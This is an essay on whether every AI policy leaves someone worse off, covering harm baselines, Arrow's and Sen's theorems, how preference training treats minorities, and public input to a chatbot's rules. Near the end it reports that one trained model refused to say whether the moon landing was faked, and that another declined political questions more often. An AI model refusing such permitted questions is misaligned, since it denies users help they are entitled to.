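*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility, or level of welfare, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. An action harms a person if her outcome is below this level and was caused by taking that action instead of an alternative that would have led to a better outcome. The test for causation can hold some facts fixed at their actual values. If we hold fixed that the cannonball killed nobody and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

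An act harms someone, rather than merely failing to benefit them, when it leaves them below the default level, which is what they can reasonably expect. A waiter in the United States relies on tips, so a customer who leaves nothing harms him. In a European country where tips are unusual, a customer who leaves nothing harms nobody. Robin can't expect golf clubs from Batman, but he might if he were Batman's long-serving caddy and received a new set every season.

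Whether a person counts as a loser also depends on which options we consider. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway. It steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. Carrying straight on would have injured him much more severely. If those were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative would have been even worse for him. Bob insists that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him. Disputes about whether an AI policy has losers can take the same form, since a person may look like a beneficiary until someone points out a better option that others had ignored.

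The two definitions give different results for the treatments above. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) sets the default level at being cured and compares all three options together. Under this definition, treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died untreated. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% of patients dead. Four fifths of those patients would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. Richens and colleagues put that figure at zero.

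Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Likewise, if a world without AI is the baseline, banning AI harms no one, not even a patient it would have cured. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison. Every action is harmless compared with itself, but that does not make it the right thing to do.

They add that under the rival definition, some harmless acts count as harmful. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot the soldier if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the first sharpshooter never fired, and if we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer harmed him by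 the rival definition.

A baseline that leaves everything as it is can look callous, as it does with the untreated patients, but it can also protect people. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. If the default is that all six continue in their present state of health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. If the default is that everyone gets the treatment they need, the five patients count as losers when Billy is spared, and they have a complaint to weigh against his. People have to judge which baseline to use, though the formulas make it clear where that judgement enters.

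Engineers who use these definitions choose different baselines. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares experts who use an AI system with the same experts working alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a default decision as the baseline and shows that an observer can roughly infer from an AI's behaviour how much harm the AI expects its decisions to cause. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the baseline is an alternative action that does worse on average. The harm rate is the share of people who would still have done better under that alternative, and it can be large.

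Changing the baseline from one comparison to the next is risky because the comparisons can form a circle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three tuberculosis treatments of which B is less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. A made-up case with three patients shows how this can happen. The first does best on C, then B, then A. The second does best on B, then A, then C. The third does best on A, then C, then B. Switching everyone from A to B makes only the third patient worse off, switching from B to C makes only the second worse off, and switching from C back to A makes only the first worse off. Each switch helps two patients and harms one, but after all three switches everyone is back on A.

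Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, a treatment that kills 100 patients who would have lived can have the same expected utility as one that kills none. Comparing every option with the same baseline also avoids cycles, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

### Four people and three baselines

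A new case involves four people, two of whom share names with people in earlier examples. Ana is a worker whose job AI can do. Ben is a patient whose disease only an AI can treat. Chen is a wealthy owner whose business would profit from AI. Dee wants there to be no machine minds at all. The figures are invented and express each person's welfare in units of money, so Dee's fall from 10 to 8 is as bad for her as losing two units of money, though she might well deny that money can measure her loss.

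| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 52 |
| AI with market shares | 7 | 12 | 60 | 8 | 87 |
| AI with shared gains | 16 | 14 | 24 | 9 | 63 |

Under market shares, people keep whatever they earn or own. Under shared gains, taxes on owners like Chen pay for Ana's income and Ben's treatment. We can suppose that these taxes discourage some investment, so the total is smaller.

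The next table lists who loses, and by how many units, against each of three baselines: the no-AI world, the shared-gains policy, and an equal split of the no-AI total, which would give each person 13 units.

| Policy | Against no AI | Against shared gains | Against 13 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nobody | Ana 6, Ben 12 | Ana 3, Ben 11, Dee 3 |
| AI with market shares | Ana 3, Dee 2 | Ana 9, Ben 2, Dee 1 | Ana 6, Ben 1, Dee 5 |
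| AI with shared gains | Chen 6, Dee 1 | Nobody | Dee 4 |

Chen's welfare under sharing is 24, which is six units less than in the no-AI world but 11 more than under an equal split. Ben gains from market shares compared with the no-AI world, but he could have had two units more. Banning AI has no losers compared with the no-AI world, but compared with an equal split, Ben loses 12 of his 14 units. A lobbyist for any of these policies could truthfully say that somebody loses under each of the others, by taking her own policy as the baseline.

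Each baseline has merits. The no-AI baseline measures what AI changes for people who have built their lives around the world as it is. But it preserves whatever was wrong with that world, including Ben's untreated disease, and it depends on a forecast, since the world would change even without AI. Using the shared-gains baseline holds governments to a policy they could have adopted, but Chen will ask why it should be this policy rather than one of the many others. The equal split gives no weight to past luck, but it also ignores effort and need, and 13 units may meet fewer of a sick man's needs than a healthy man's. It is also unclear which total to divide. An equal split of the shared-gains total would give each person 15.75 units, and Ben would then be a loser under sharing.

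Falling short of a baseline is also different from suffering harm. Under shared gains, Dee is four units below the equal split, but she was already three below it before anyone built an AI. No policy in the table gives her more than 10. *Quantifying Harm* measures harm by subtracting what a person gets from the default level or the best available alternative, whichever is lower. With a default of 13, sharing harms Dee by only one unit, because only one unit of her shortfall was avoidable.

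### Losing an unjust advantage

If Chen got rich by bribing officials to shut down his competitors, it is less obvious that sharing harms him by taking away six units. It is even less obvious that an AI harms a dictator who loses power because it counts the votes honestly, or a slaveholder whose slaves escape with its help.

They do seem to lose. The dictator had a palace and now has a cell, and his life is going worse by almost any theory of welfare. On this view, whether he has lost is a question of fact, separate from whether he deserved to lose. The distinction is useful in practice. Even people who are glad that he fell may want to know how his fall hurt his children, and a government that expects powerful men to lose can prepare for their resistance. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for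 the people they had enslaved.

To many people now, that looks like paying a thief to return stolen goods. This suggests the opposite answer, that a person loses only if he ends up with less than he was entitled to, and nobody is entitled to own other people. We can express this view with the default utility of Beckers and colleagues, although they do not discuss slavery. Robin suffers no harm when Batman keeps the golf clubs, because he had no right to expect them, and a slaveholder has even less right to expect unpaid labour. If we set the slaveholder's default at the welfare he would have had without slaves, freeing them does not harm him. The drawback is that people must agree about justice before they can agree about who has lost, and Chen may sincerely believe that he earned every unit.

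It seems clearer to say that the slaveholder loses when his slaves are freed, and that his loss is no reason to keep slavery. But whether or not he counts as a loser, his case doesn't support the objection to Friendly AI. If he does, an AI can make some people lose without being unfriendly in any sense that should trouble us, since few people would call an AI unfriendly for freeing slaves. If he doesn't, some people who look like losers are not.

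### Wishing others ill

Imagine Ana's neighbour Greg hates her and wants her to suffer. An AI finds her a good job, and this makes him miserable. Greg's wish is an external preference, meaning one about how other people live or what they receive.

The case for counting Greg's loss is that his misery is real. A hedonist has to count it, as he would count the misery of a man whose dog had died. A desire theorist who counts all desires must count Greg's frustrated wish, even if Greg never hears about the job. Ignoring that wish would mean letting somebody decide whose wants are respectable, and people in power have often dismissed the wants of minorities as perverse.

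But it seems wrong that Ana's life should have to go badly for nobody to lose. If Greg cares only about how badly Ana is doing, and she does not care about him, then every change in her welfare makes one of them worse off, so one malicious person guarantees that any policy affecting Ana has a loser. Many people would conclude that hatred should not give Greg this kind of veto, and that his wish is in any case about Ana's life and not his own. They can still admit that his misery is bad for him and hope he gets over it.

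Ignoring all external preferences would go too far. A mother's wish for her son to be happy is an external preference, and so is Dee's wish for a world without machine minds. Neither woman wishes anyone ill, unless the machines have interests. If Dee's entire loss comes from her wish, leaving out external preferences means she no longer counts as a loser, and Chen becomes the only person who loses from sharing compared with no AI. That would be convenient for the people who want to build AI, and Dee could fairly complain that they had redefined her loss away. Leaving out only malicious wishes is easier to defend, though malice can be hard to tell from a sense of justice. For example, a woman who wants the man who robbed her to go to prison also wants him to suffer.

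### What "someone always loses" can mean

Some readings of the claim that someone must always lose are true whatever anyone does. Every policy leaves somebody worse off than some baseline, because we can always imagine that person with one more unit of welfare. This applies to banning AI or giving out free vaccines as much as to building AI. Also, if a policy changes how welfare is distributed without raising the total, somebody must end up with less than before. But AI might raise the total, as it does in the invented case.

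The claim that someone must always lose is false if it means that every policy has losers against every baseline. A policy has no losers compared with itself. One less trivial counterexample is the gentle setting of the traffic lights, which got every commuter to work sooner than the old lights did.

A more substantial reading is that every feasible AI policy leaves someone worse off than she would have been without AI. Both AI policies in the table do this, but there are other possible policies, and whether anyone could compensate Ana and Dee out of the larger total is an empirical question. With eight billion people, the claim is very probably true if we judge by how things turn out. A large policy changes who is on which road at which moment, so somebody will die in a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Moving a few thousand bus stops would have losers for the same reason.

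Judging people's prospects in advance makes it harder to establish the claim that someone must always lose. Of every 1,000 patients, Treatment 2 kills 100 who would have lived without it, but before anyone knows who is allergic, it raises each patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%. All 1,000 could sensibly ask for it if no better treatment existed. The objection would be strong if every feasible AI policy gave some people worse prospects from the start, as market shares do for Ana, who can already see that the AI does her job.

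## Why no AI policy can be everyone's first choice

If Ana, Ben, Chen and Dee rank the three policies in the example by their own welfare, Ana and Ben put shared gains first, Chen puts market shares first and Dee puts a world without AI first. Whichever policy they end up with, at least two of the four would have preferred another.

This kind of disagreement provides the best argument for the claim that every AI policy has objectors:

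1. People rank the feasible AI policies differently, and at least two people have different first choices.
2. Only one policy can hold, and it holds for everyone.
3. So whichever policy holds, someone gets less than she wanted.

Two people are enough to show that no AI policy can be everyone's first choice. Chen strictly prefers market shares to everything else, and Dee strictly prefers a world without AI. Under either policy, one of them misses their first choice, and under any third policy, both do. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because one of them will still be disappointed by the result. Adding more people doesn't help either, because Chen and Dee will still be among them.

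The proof depends on the word "strictly". If Dee liked market shares just as much as a world without AI, both people could get a first choice.

Some differences between rankings rest on factual mistakes and might disappear if people knew more. But the first premise would hold even if everyone were perfectly informed, as long as two people wanted the same money. Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about their own income. Whatever policy you propose, Ana would prefer the same policy with one more pound for her and one less for Ben, and Ben would prefer the reverse. This makes the premise nearly certain, but it also shows how easily a policy can fail to be someone's first choice, since Ana's first choice is a policy that gives her everything.

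The second premise is true of some AI policies and false of others. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (Miller, 2022) describes a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and cannot please all of them all the time. The living room can have only one temperature, but the robot could read a different story to each family member.

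### One AI and two people

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic accepted a version of this conclusion in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper about trying to build a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot. In an appendix, they describe alignment as roughly how similarly two agents rank outcomes. An AI whose only desire was to see one woman's desires satisfied would be maximally aligned with her. But they think it very likely that "a single AI cannot be maximally aligned with any two different humans", because any two people have at least some conflicting desires or values. If a man asks for help building a bomb to use against others, an assistant that refuses is to that extent not aligned with him.

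The concession is about maximal alignment, and alignment in this sense comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues leave open how to measure it. One simple method is to count the pairs of policies that two rankings put in the same order. Suppose an AI adopts Ana's ranking, with shared gains first, no AI second and market shares last. It agrees with Ana on all three pairs, with Ben and Dee on two each, and with Chen on none, because his ranking is the reverse of hers. Under the AI's top-ranked policy, shared gains, Chen is still the best off of the four, though he may resent having less than he would without AI.

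### Arrow's theorem

If people can't all have their first choice, they need a rule for combining their rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) summarises most of them. The remaining one is the standard condition that no single person's ranking may always decide the result.

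- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive ranking. That is, it compares any two options, and if it puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it puts x above y. This is the unanimity or Pareto condition.
- Its order for x and y depends only on how people order x and y, whatever they think of a third option. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
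- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions.

An example in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) shows where familiar rules fail. In it, people rank three AI outputs, which we can imagine as a medical chatbot's brief, full and cautious answers to the same question.

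| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Brief | Full | Cautious |
| 45% | Full | Cautious | Brief |
| 25% | Cautious | Brief | Full |

In pairwise votes, brief beats full by 55% to 45%, full beats cautious by 75% to 25%, and cautious beats brief by 70% to 30%. The majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did with the three tuberculosis treatments, so majority voting fails the condition of transitivity.

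Other rules avoid the circle but produce different winners. If we count only first choices, full wins with 45%. If we eliminate cautious, which has the fewest first choices, and pass its votes to brief, brief wins with 55%.

The Borda count gives each answer two points for every rater who ranks it first and one point for every rater who ranks it second. For every 100 raters, full gets 120 points, cautious gets 95 and brief gets 85. This ranking is complete and transitive, but the rule fails the independence condition. Suppose the 45% who like full best move cautious from second place to last. No rater has changed their mind about full and brief, but brief now beats full by 130 points to 120.

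Arrow's theorem limits rules for combining rankings, whatever their effect on welfare. It would apply even if all three answers were equally good for every patient's health. A rule counts as failing if it breaks down for even one possible combination of rankings, so some groups may have no trouble. For example, suppose people are voting on a speed limit for delivery robots, and each has a favourite speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. If the number of voters is odd, majority votes between pairs of speeds will never form a circle.

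Arrow's rules also use only rankings. If we could measure how well off each person would be under each policy, a rule could add up the figures. In the example of the four people, that puts market shares first, shared gains second and no AI last. This ranking is consistent, though Ana has good reason to dislike it.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 another economist, Amartya Sen, found a conflict between unanimity and personal freedom. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

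Prude would most like nobody to read the book. But if someone must, he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd, so his ranking from best to worst is nobody, Prude, Lewd. Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more, so his ranking is Prude, Lewd, nobody.

Sen assumes very little freedom, which he calls minimal liberalism. At least two people each get to decide between one pair of outcomes that differ only in a matter personal to them. He also assumes that the group never chooses an outcome if everyone prefers another available one.

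- Should Prude read it? The only difference between this and nobody reading it is what Prude reads, and he prefers not to, so his freedom excludes it.
- Should nobody read it? The only difference between this and Lewd reading it is what Lewd reads, and he prefers to read it, so his freedom excludes this too.
- Should Lewd read it? Both men would prefer Prude to read it, so unanimity excludes the last outcome.

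Sen's theorem is that no rule can satisfy both minimal liberalism and unanimity for every possible combination of preferences, because for some combinations the two conditions together rule out every option. His proof uses neither transitivity nor the independence condition, so giving up independence, as the Borda count does to avoid Arrow's theorem, doesn't help here.

Sen's result, like Arrow's, is about rules and doesn't show that either man suffers. If each decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both men rank that below Prude reading it, but only because each has an external preference about the other's reading. If Lewd cared only about what he read, he would no longer want Prude to have the book, and the paradox would disappear. Someone who wants to protect personal freedom can therefore answer Sen by giving unanimity less weight when it depends on people's wishes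 about one another's private lives.

### From voting theory to AI

Mishra applies both theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. He concludes that no unique voting rule can align an AI democratically, and that any AI built this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He distinguishes this result from the obvious point that democratic decisions leave a minority unhappy. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build AIs for particular groups of users.

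But his conclusion about users doesn't follow. The fact that every rule fails for some possible set of rankings doesn't show that an actual AI is misaligned with any actual user, let alone all of them.

Mishra's AI version of Sen's story also fails to produce the paradox. Two raters consider whether an AI should call a political party "fascist", "not fascist" or "complicated". Rater A ranks the answers, from best to worst, "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and rater B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets B decide between "complicated" and each of the other two answers. The result is B's ranking, which no unanimous preference contradicts. The paradox would arise only if B ranked "fascist" first, but he strongly rejects that description.

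Sen's argument carries over to AI if we replace the novel with, say, an AI companion that Prude considers corrupting. But it applies to fewer cases than Mishra suggests. He imagines a student who wants a classroom chatbot to avoid language she finds racist, and infers that no democratically trained model could respect every user's such private preferences. A setting on each student's screen would respect her preference without affecting anyone else. The paradox arises only if students also have preferences about what the chatbot says to their classmates.

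In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, partly because an AI might be able to compare one person's preferences with another's. He relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to rank populations of different sizes.

In the simplest of these theorems, Arrhenius combines four principles. By the first, some small population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. By the second, making these happy people slightly happier and adding a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living is no worse. By the third, which favours equality, spreading welfare evenly at a level between those of the two groups is no worse either, if the added group is large enough. That level can still be very low. By the fourth,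 raising everyone a little above it is an improvement. The result is a vast population of lives barely worth living that is better than the small happy one, which contradicts the first principle.

An AI with a complete ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one principle that many people find compelling. Eckersley recommends that AIs making high-stakes decisions be uncertain about their goals. They could do this by treating some outcomes as impossible to compare, or by assigning probabilities to different rankings. He proves that with probabilities, at least one of the four principles still has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. Every ranking violates at least one of them, so the four chances add up to at least 100%. With a circle of n principles, that minimum is 1/n.

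These theorems don't support the claim that every policy has objectors, because they don't depend on disagreement. A single person who held all four principles would face the same contradiction. The theorems also concern choices about how many people should exist, which a town doesn't have to make when it sets its traffic lights. But Eckersley argues that such choices already arise in medicine and government. He points out that the theorems apply equally to the measures that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British health service use to value lives. Health ministries have acted without a satisfactory ranking for decades, and an AI could do so too.

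An uncertain AI still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests that an AI that cannot decide might do nothing, ask a human, look for a better option or pick at random, but he admits that none of these is ideal. Chen and Dee will still want different things whichever it does.

### How preference training treats a minority

RLHF combines people's preferences by a particular rule, which researchers have identified. The process usually has three steps. First, raters pick the answer they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Finally, they train the AI to give high-scoring answers.

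The fitting step generally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into the probability that a rater picks answer a over answer b:

```
P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))
```

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a bigger gap makes the choice more predictable.

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their poems are any good. Of the raters who compare its answers, 60% always prefer a direct verdict and 40% always prefer a gentle one. The reward model must fit all these choices with one score for each kind of answer. In the best fit, the direct verdict scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A single rater with a weak preference, who picked the direct verdict six times out of ten, would have produced the same data. In effect, the formula treats the minority's consistent preference as occasional mistakes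 by the majority.

The training step then widens the gap. A model that only maximises its score will always be direct, because every gentle answer lowers its average score. In practice, developers also penalise the model for straying from its original behaviour. If it was originally direct half the time, a penalty with a weight of 1 makes it direct 60% of the time. A lighter penalty, with a weight of 0.1, makes it direct 98% of the time, so a 60% majority can get its way in almost every answer.

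*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context, since developers pool the choices anonymously. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

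They prove that, with hidden context, preference learning ranks answers by the Borda count, which they define as the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the others. They also prove that no method which sees only comparisons can always find the answer with the highest average value. In an invented example, 80% of students lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, for an average gain of 1.2. If the 20% gained only 1 unit each, there would be an average loss of 0.6. In both cases, 80% of students would prefer the answer that leaves out the grant, so no method could tell from their comparisons whether the chatbot should mention it.

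The Borda count gives less weight to extreme feelings than an average would. This fails the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could also be dangerous. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters disagree. In one test, half the data came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A version of their model that used the low end of each range did so for 13%, but it was slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

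More recent work supports this general picture but disputes some details. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "minority erasure" among the failures to expect from Borda-like training, as well as the risk that adding near-copies of an answer changes which one wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison, whereas the Borda count does not always follow them. With only two answers, both rules pick the one the majority prefers, so the 40% lose either way.

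According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style all at once. If each of these splits people 60/40 and the splits are independent, about 6% of users are in the minority on all three and only about 22% are in the majority on all three. Under a policy that followed the majority on each, nearly four fifths of users would therefore miss their first choice on at least one.

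### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues responded to this problem in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward model for each group of users and then trains the AI to make the lowest group score as high as possible. Suppose the chatbot could also give the poets a balanced answer that everyone likes fairly well. The values in this table are invented, and each rater always picks the answer she values more.

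| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gentle | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary preference training still chooses the direct answer, because 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. Max-min training chooses the balanced one, which raises both the minority's score and the average. If no balanced answer exists, max-min training makes the AI direct half the time and gentle half the time. Each group then gets 0.5, and the average falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The method also depends on how developers draw the groups, since a tiny group that hates every ordinary answer could determine which answers everyone else gets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says such methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but cautions that some of the research on links to voting theory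 is still in preprints.

Even people who care only about the average have reason to worry about pooled training. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. In the table, the best average is 0.7 and direct delivers 0.6, so the ratio is about 1.17. In the paper's model, each person assigns answers values between 0 and 1 and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, where β measures how reliably people pick the answer they like more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

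If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below this:

```
(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)
```

At β = 5, this is about 2.5. Suppose a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the few who love it choose it almost every time and the many who don't are close to indifferent. Every other pair also splits evenly, so nobody could tell from the data that one answer is special. But its average value is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the average of 0.08 for each of the others.

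Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse, and its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β when the model must stay close to its original behaviour. These are worst cases over all possible populations, not estimates for any chatbot in use. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities as such. If it could choose only between the direct and gentle answers, it too would give everyone the direct one.

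### When one policy need not fit all

The methods discussed so far give all users the same answer or the same mixture of answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) drop this requirement in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In their example, there are two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any single answer or mixture has an average value of 1/2. An AI that can tell the types apart gives every user her first choice, so the average is 1 and the second premise of the argument is false in this case.

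Real groups overlap, and the same user may be a teenager, a nurse and a Spanish speaker. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that learns from one comparison per user and gives a guarantee to every group on a list set in advance. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured value with the held-back ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more value. Their method lowered this to 1.08.

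A test with four coffees is small, and Brodkey and colleagues also prove that their method cannot improve on the worst case when the AI's information about its users reveals nothing about their preferences. But what one person drinks makes almost no difference to anyone else, so we would expect personal treatment to work here. It would not help Dee, because no setting on her own screen can rid the world of machine minds. Letting everyone choose their own AI could count as a policy, but Dee ranks it below a ban.

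When everyone must live with the same decision, designers can at least limit how badly anyone does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise total welfare while keeping the harm to any individual or group below a set bound. These methods work only if people's welfare depends linearly on a fixed list of features. The paper illustrates them with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies. Such a bound makes sense only if some people can miss their first choice without much harm.

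### Falling short of a first choice

Suppose Ana wants Thai food and Ben wants Italian, and the friend who is treating them books an Indian restaurant that both like. Both miss their first choice, but neither has any reason to think the friend unfriendly, because he was plainly trying to please them and left them better off than if they had stayed at home. When its premises hold, the argument from conflicting rankings proves that someone will miss their first choice, but not that they will object. That would follow only if they judged anything less than their favourite unfriendly, and most people don't judge their friends, doctors or governments that way.

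Readers of Miller's post made the same point. One wrote that it is no problem if the United States government imperfectly shares his values, but it would be a problem if the government might decide to kill him. Another argued that an AI could improve the world in ways that would please almost everyone, such as by saving someone who is dying of cancer. Miller agreed in principle but replied that billions of people believe death is natural and good, and might consider an AI evil for inventing regenerative medicine. He gave no evidence for that number. If he is right, many people would object to the AI, but a woman who refuses the treatment loses nothing when her neighbour accepts it, unless we count her wishes about how long her neighbour should live.

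Pairwise comparisons may also make people look harder to satisfy than they are. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that more than one answer had majority support for 79% of the prompts studied. A rater who would be happy with either of two answers must still pick one when the form allows only one, and training then discards an answer that most people would have accepted. Pairwise choices also leave out how strongly people feel, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes, and whether they are choosing for themselves or for the public good.

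None of this excuses an AI that seriously harms the people it disappoints. If the college chatbot describes the Pell Grant to everyone, a student from a wealthy family gets his second choice and wastes half a minute. If it leaves the grant out, a student from a poor family gets her second choice, and she may never find out that she could have afforded college.

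## How far people disagree about what AI should do

Any given AI policy almost certainly has at least one objector among eight billion people. No survey could rule this out, since even 99% support would leave 80 million people who don't support the policy. But we can use surveys to learn how many people object, what they object to, and whether a different rule would have suited them better.

### Rules written by the public

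Anthropic trains its Claude chatbots on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. In 2023 it invited about 1,000 American adults to help write an alternative list. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants proposed more than a thousand others. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense,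 insults and irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

```
consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)
```

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. Multiplying these chances stops a big group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If everyone in A agrees but only 10% of B do, it is 0.1, however large A is.

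The median score was 0.70, which a statement gets when about 84% of each group agree with it. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. Neither group's share can be more than 1, so by the researchers' estimate at least 96% of each group agreed with the top statement, a rule about a chatbot. Yudkowsky imagined about the same level of agreement that exterminating humanity is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also measured the gap between the share of the whole sample that agreed with each statement and the share that disagreed. The median gap was 75 percentage points, so most statements had a clear majority on one side.

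Anthropic left out the statements that divided people most. The researchers wanted the public's list to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the company's own, so they took statements from the top of the ranking until they had enough. The cutoff was a score of 0.723, above the median of 0.70, so more than half of the statements were excluded. Moderators had already removed some proposals that called for action outside the conversation, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity, because this kind of training could not make a chatbot do it. Such a rule would probably have divided voters more than a rule about being polite.

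### What wins broad agreement

Under the rules that made the list, answers should be honest, easy to understand, respectful, unbiased and adaptable to people with disabilities. One rule is that the AI should choose the response that is "most friendly". A landlord and his tenant can both vote for that rule because it doesn't specify which of them the AI should be friendly to when they argue about the rent.

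People who agree on a rule can still disagree about how to apply it. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's list of rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's list explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public had asked for objectivity, and most people would call the first model's answer objective. But someone who believes NASA filmed the landing in a studio may have voted for the same rule and would think the model had broken it.

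On political opinions, the model trained on the public's list declined to answer more often, and its answers matched the views of every ideological group less closely, by two or three percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the rules about impartiality. Leaving a dispute out of the constitution doesn't settle what the AI should do when a user raises it, and an AI that declines to answer will annoy people who wanted help.

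*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives some evidence on whether vague rules win wider support, using other Polis discussions in which voters also fell into two opposed groups. Far fewer people agreed strongly with the more ambiguous statements, and more agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. The study compared different statements, not clearer and vaguer versions of the same one, so other differences between them may explain the result. But it suggests that vagueness mostly makes supporters less keen and does not win over many opponents. If so, the agreement on honesty and clarity is probably real, even though people would sometimes apply the rules differently.

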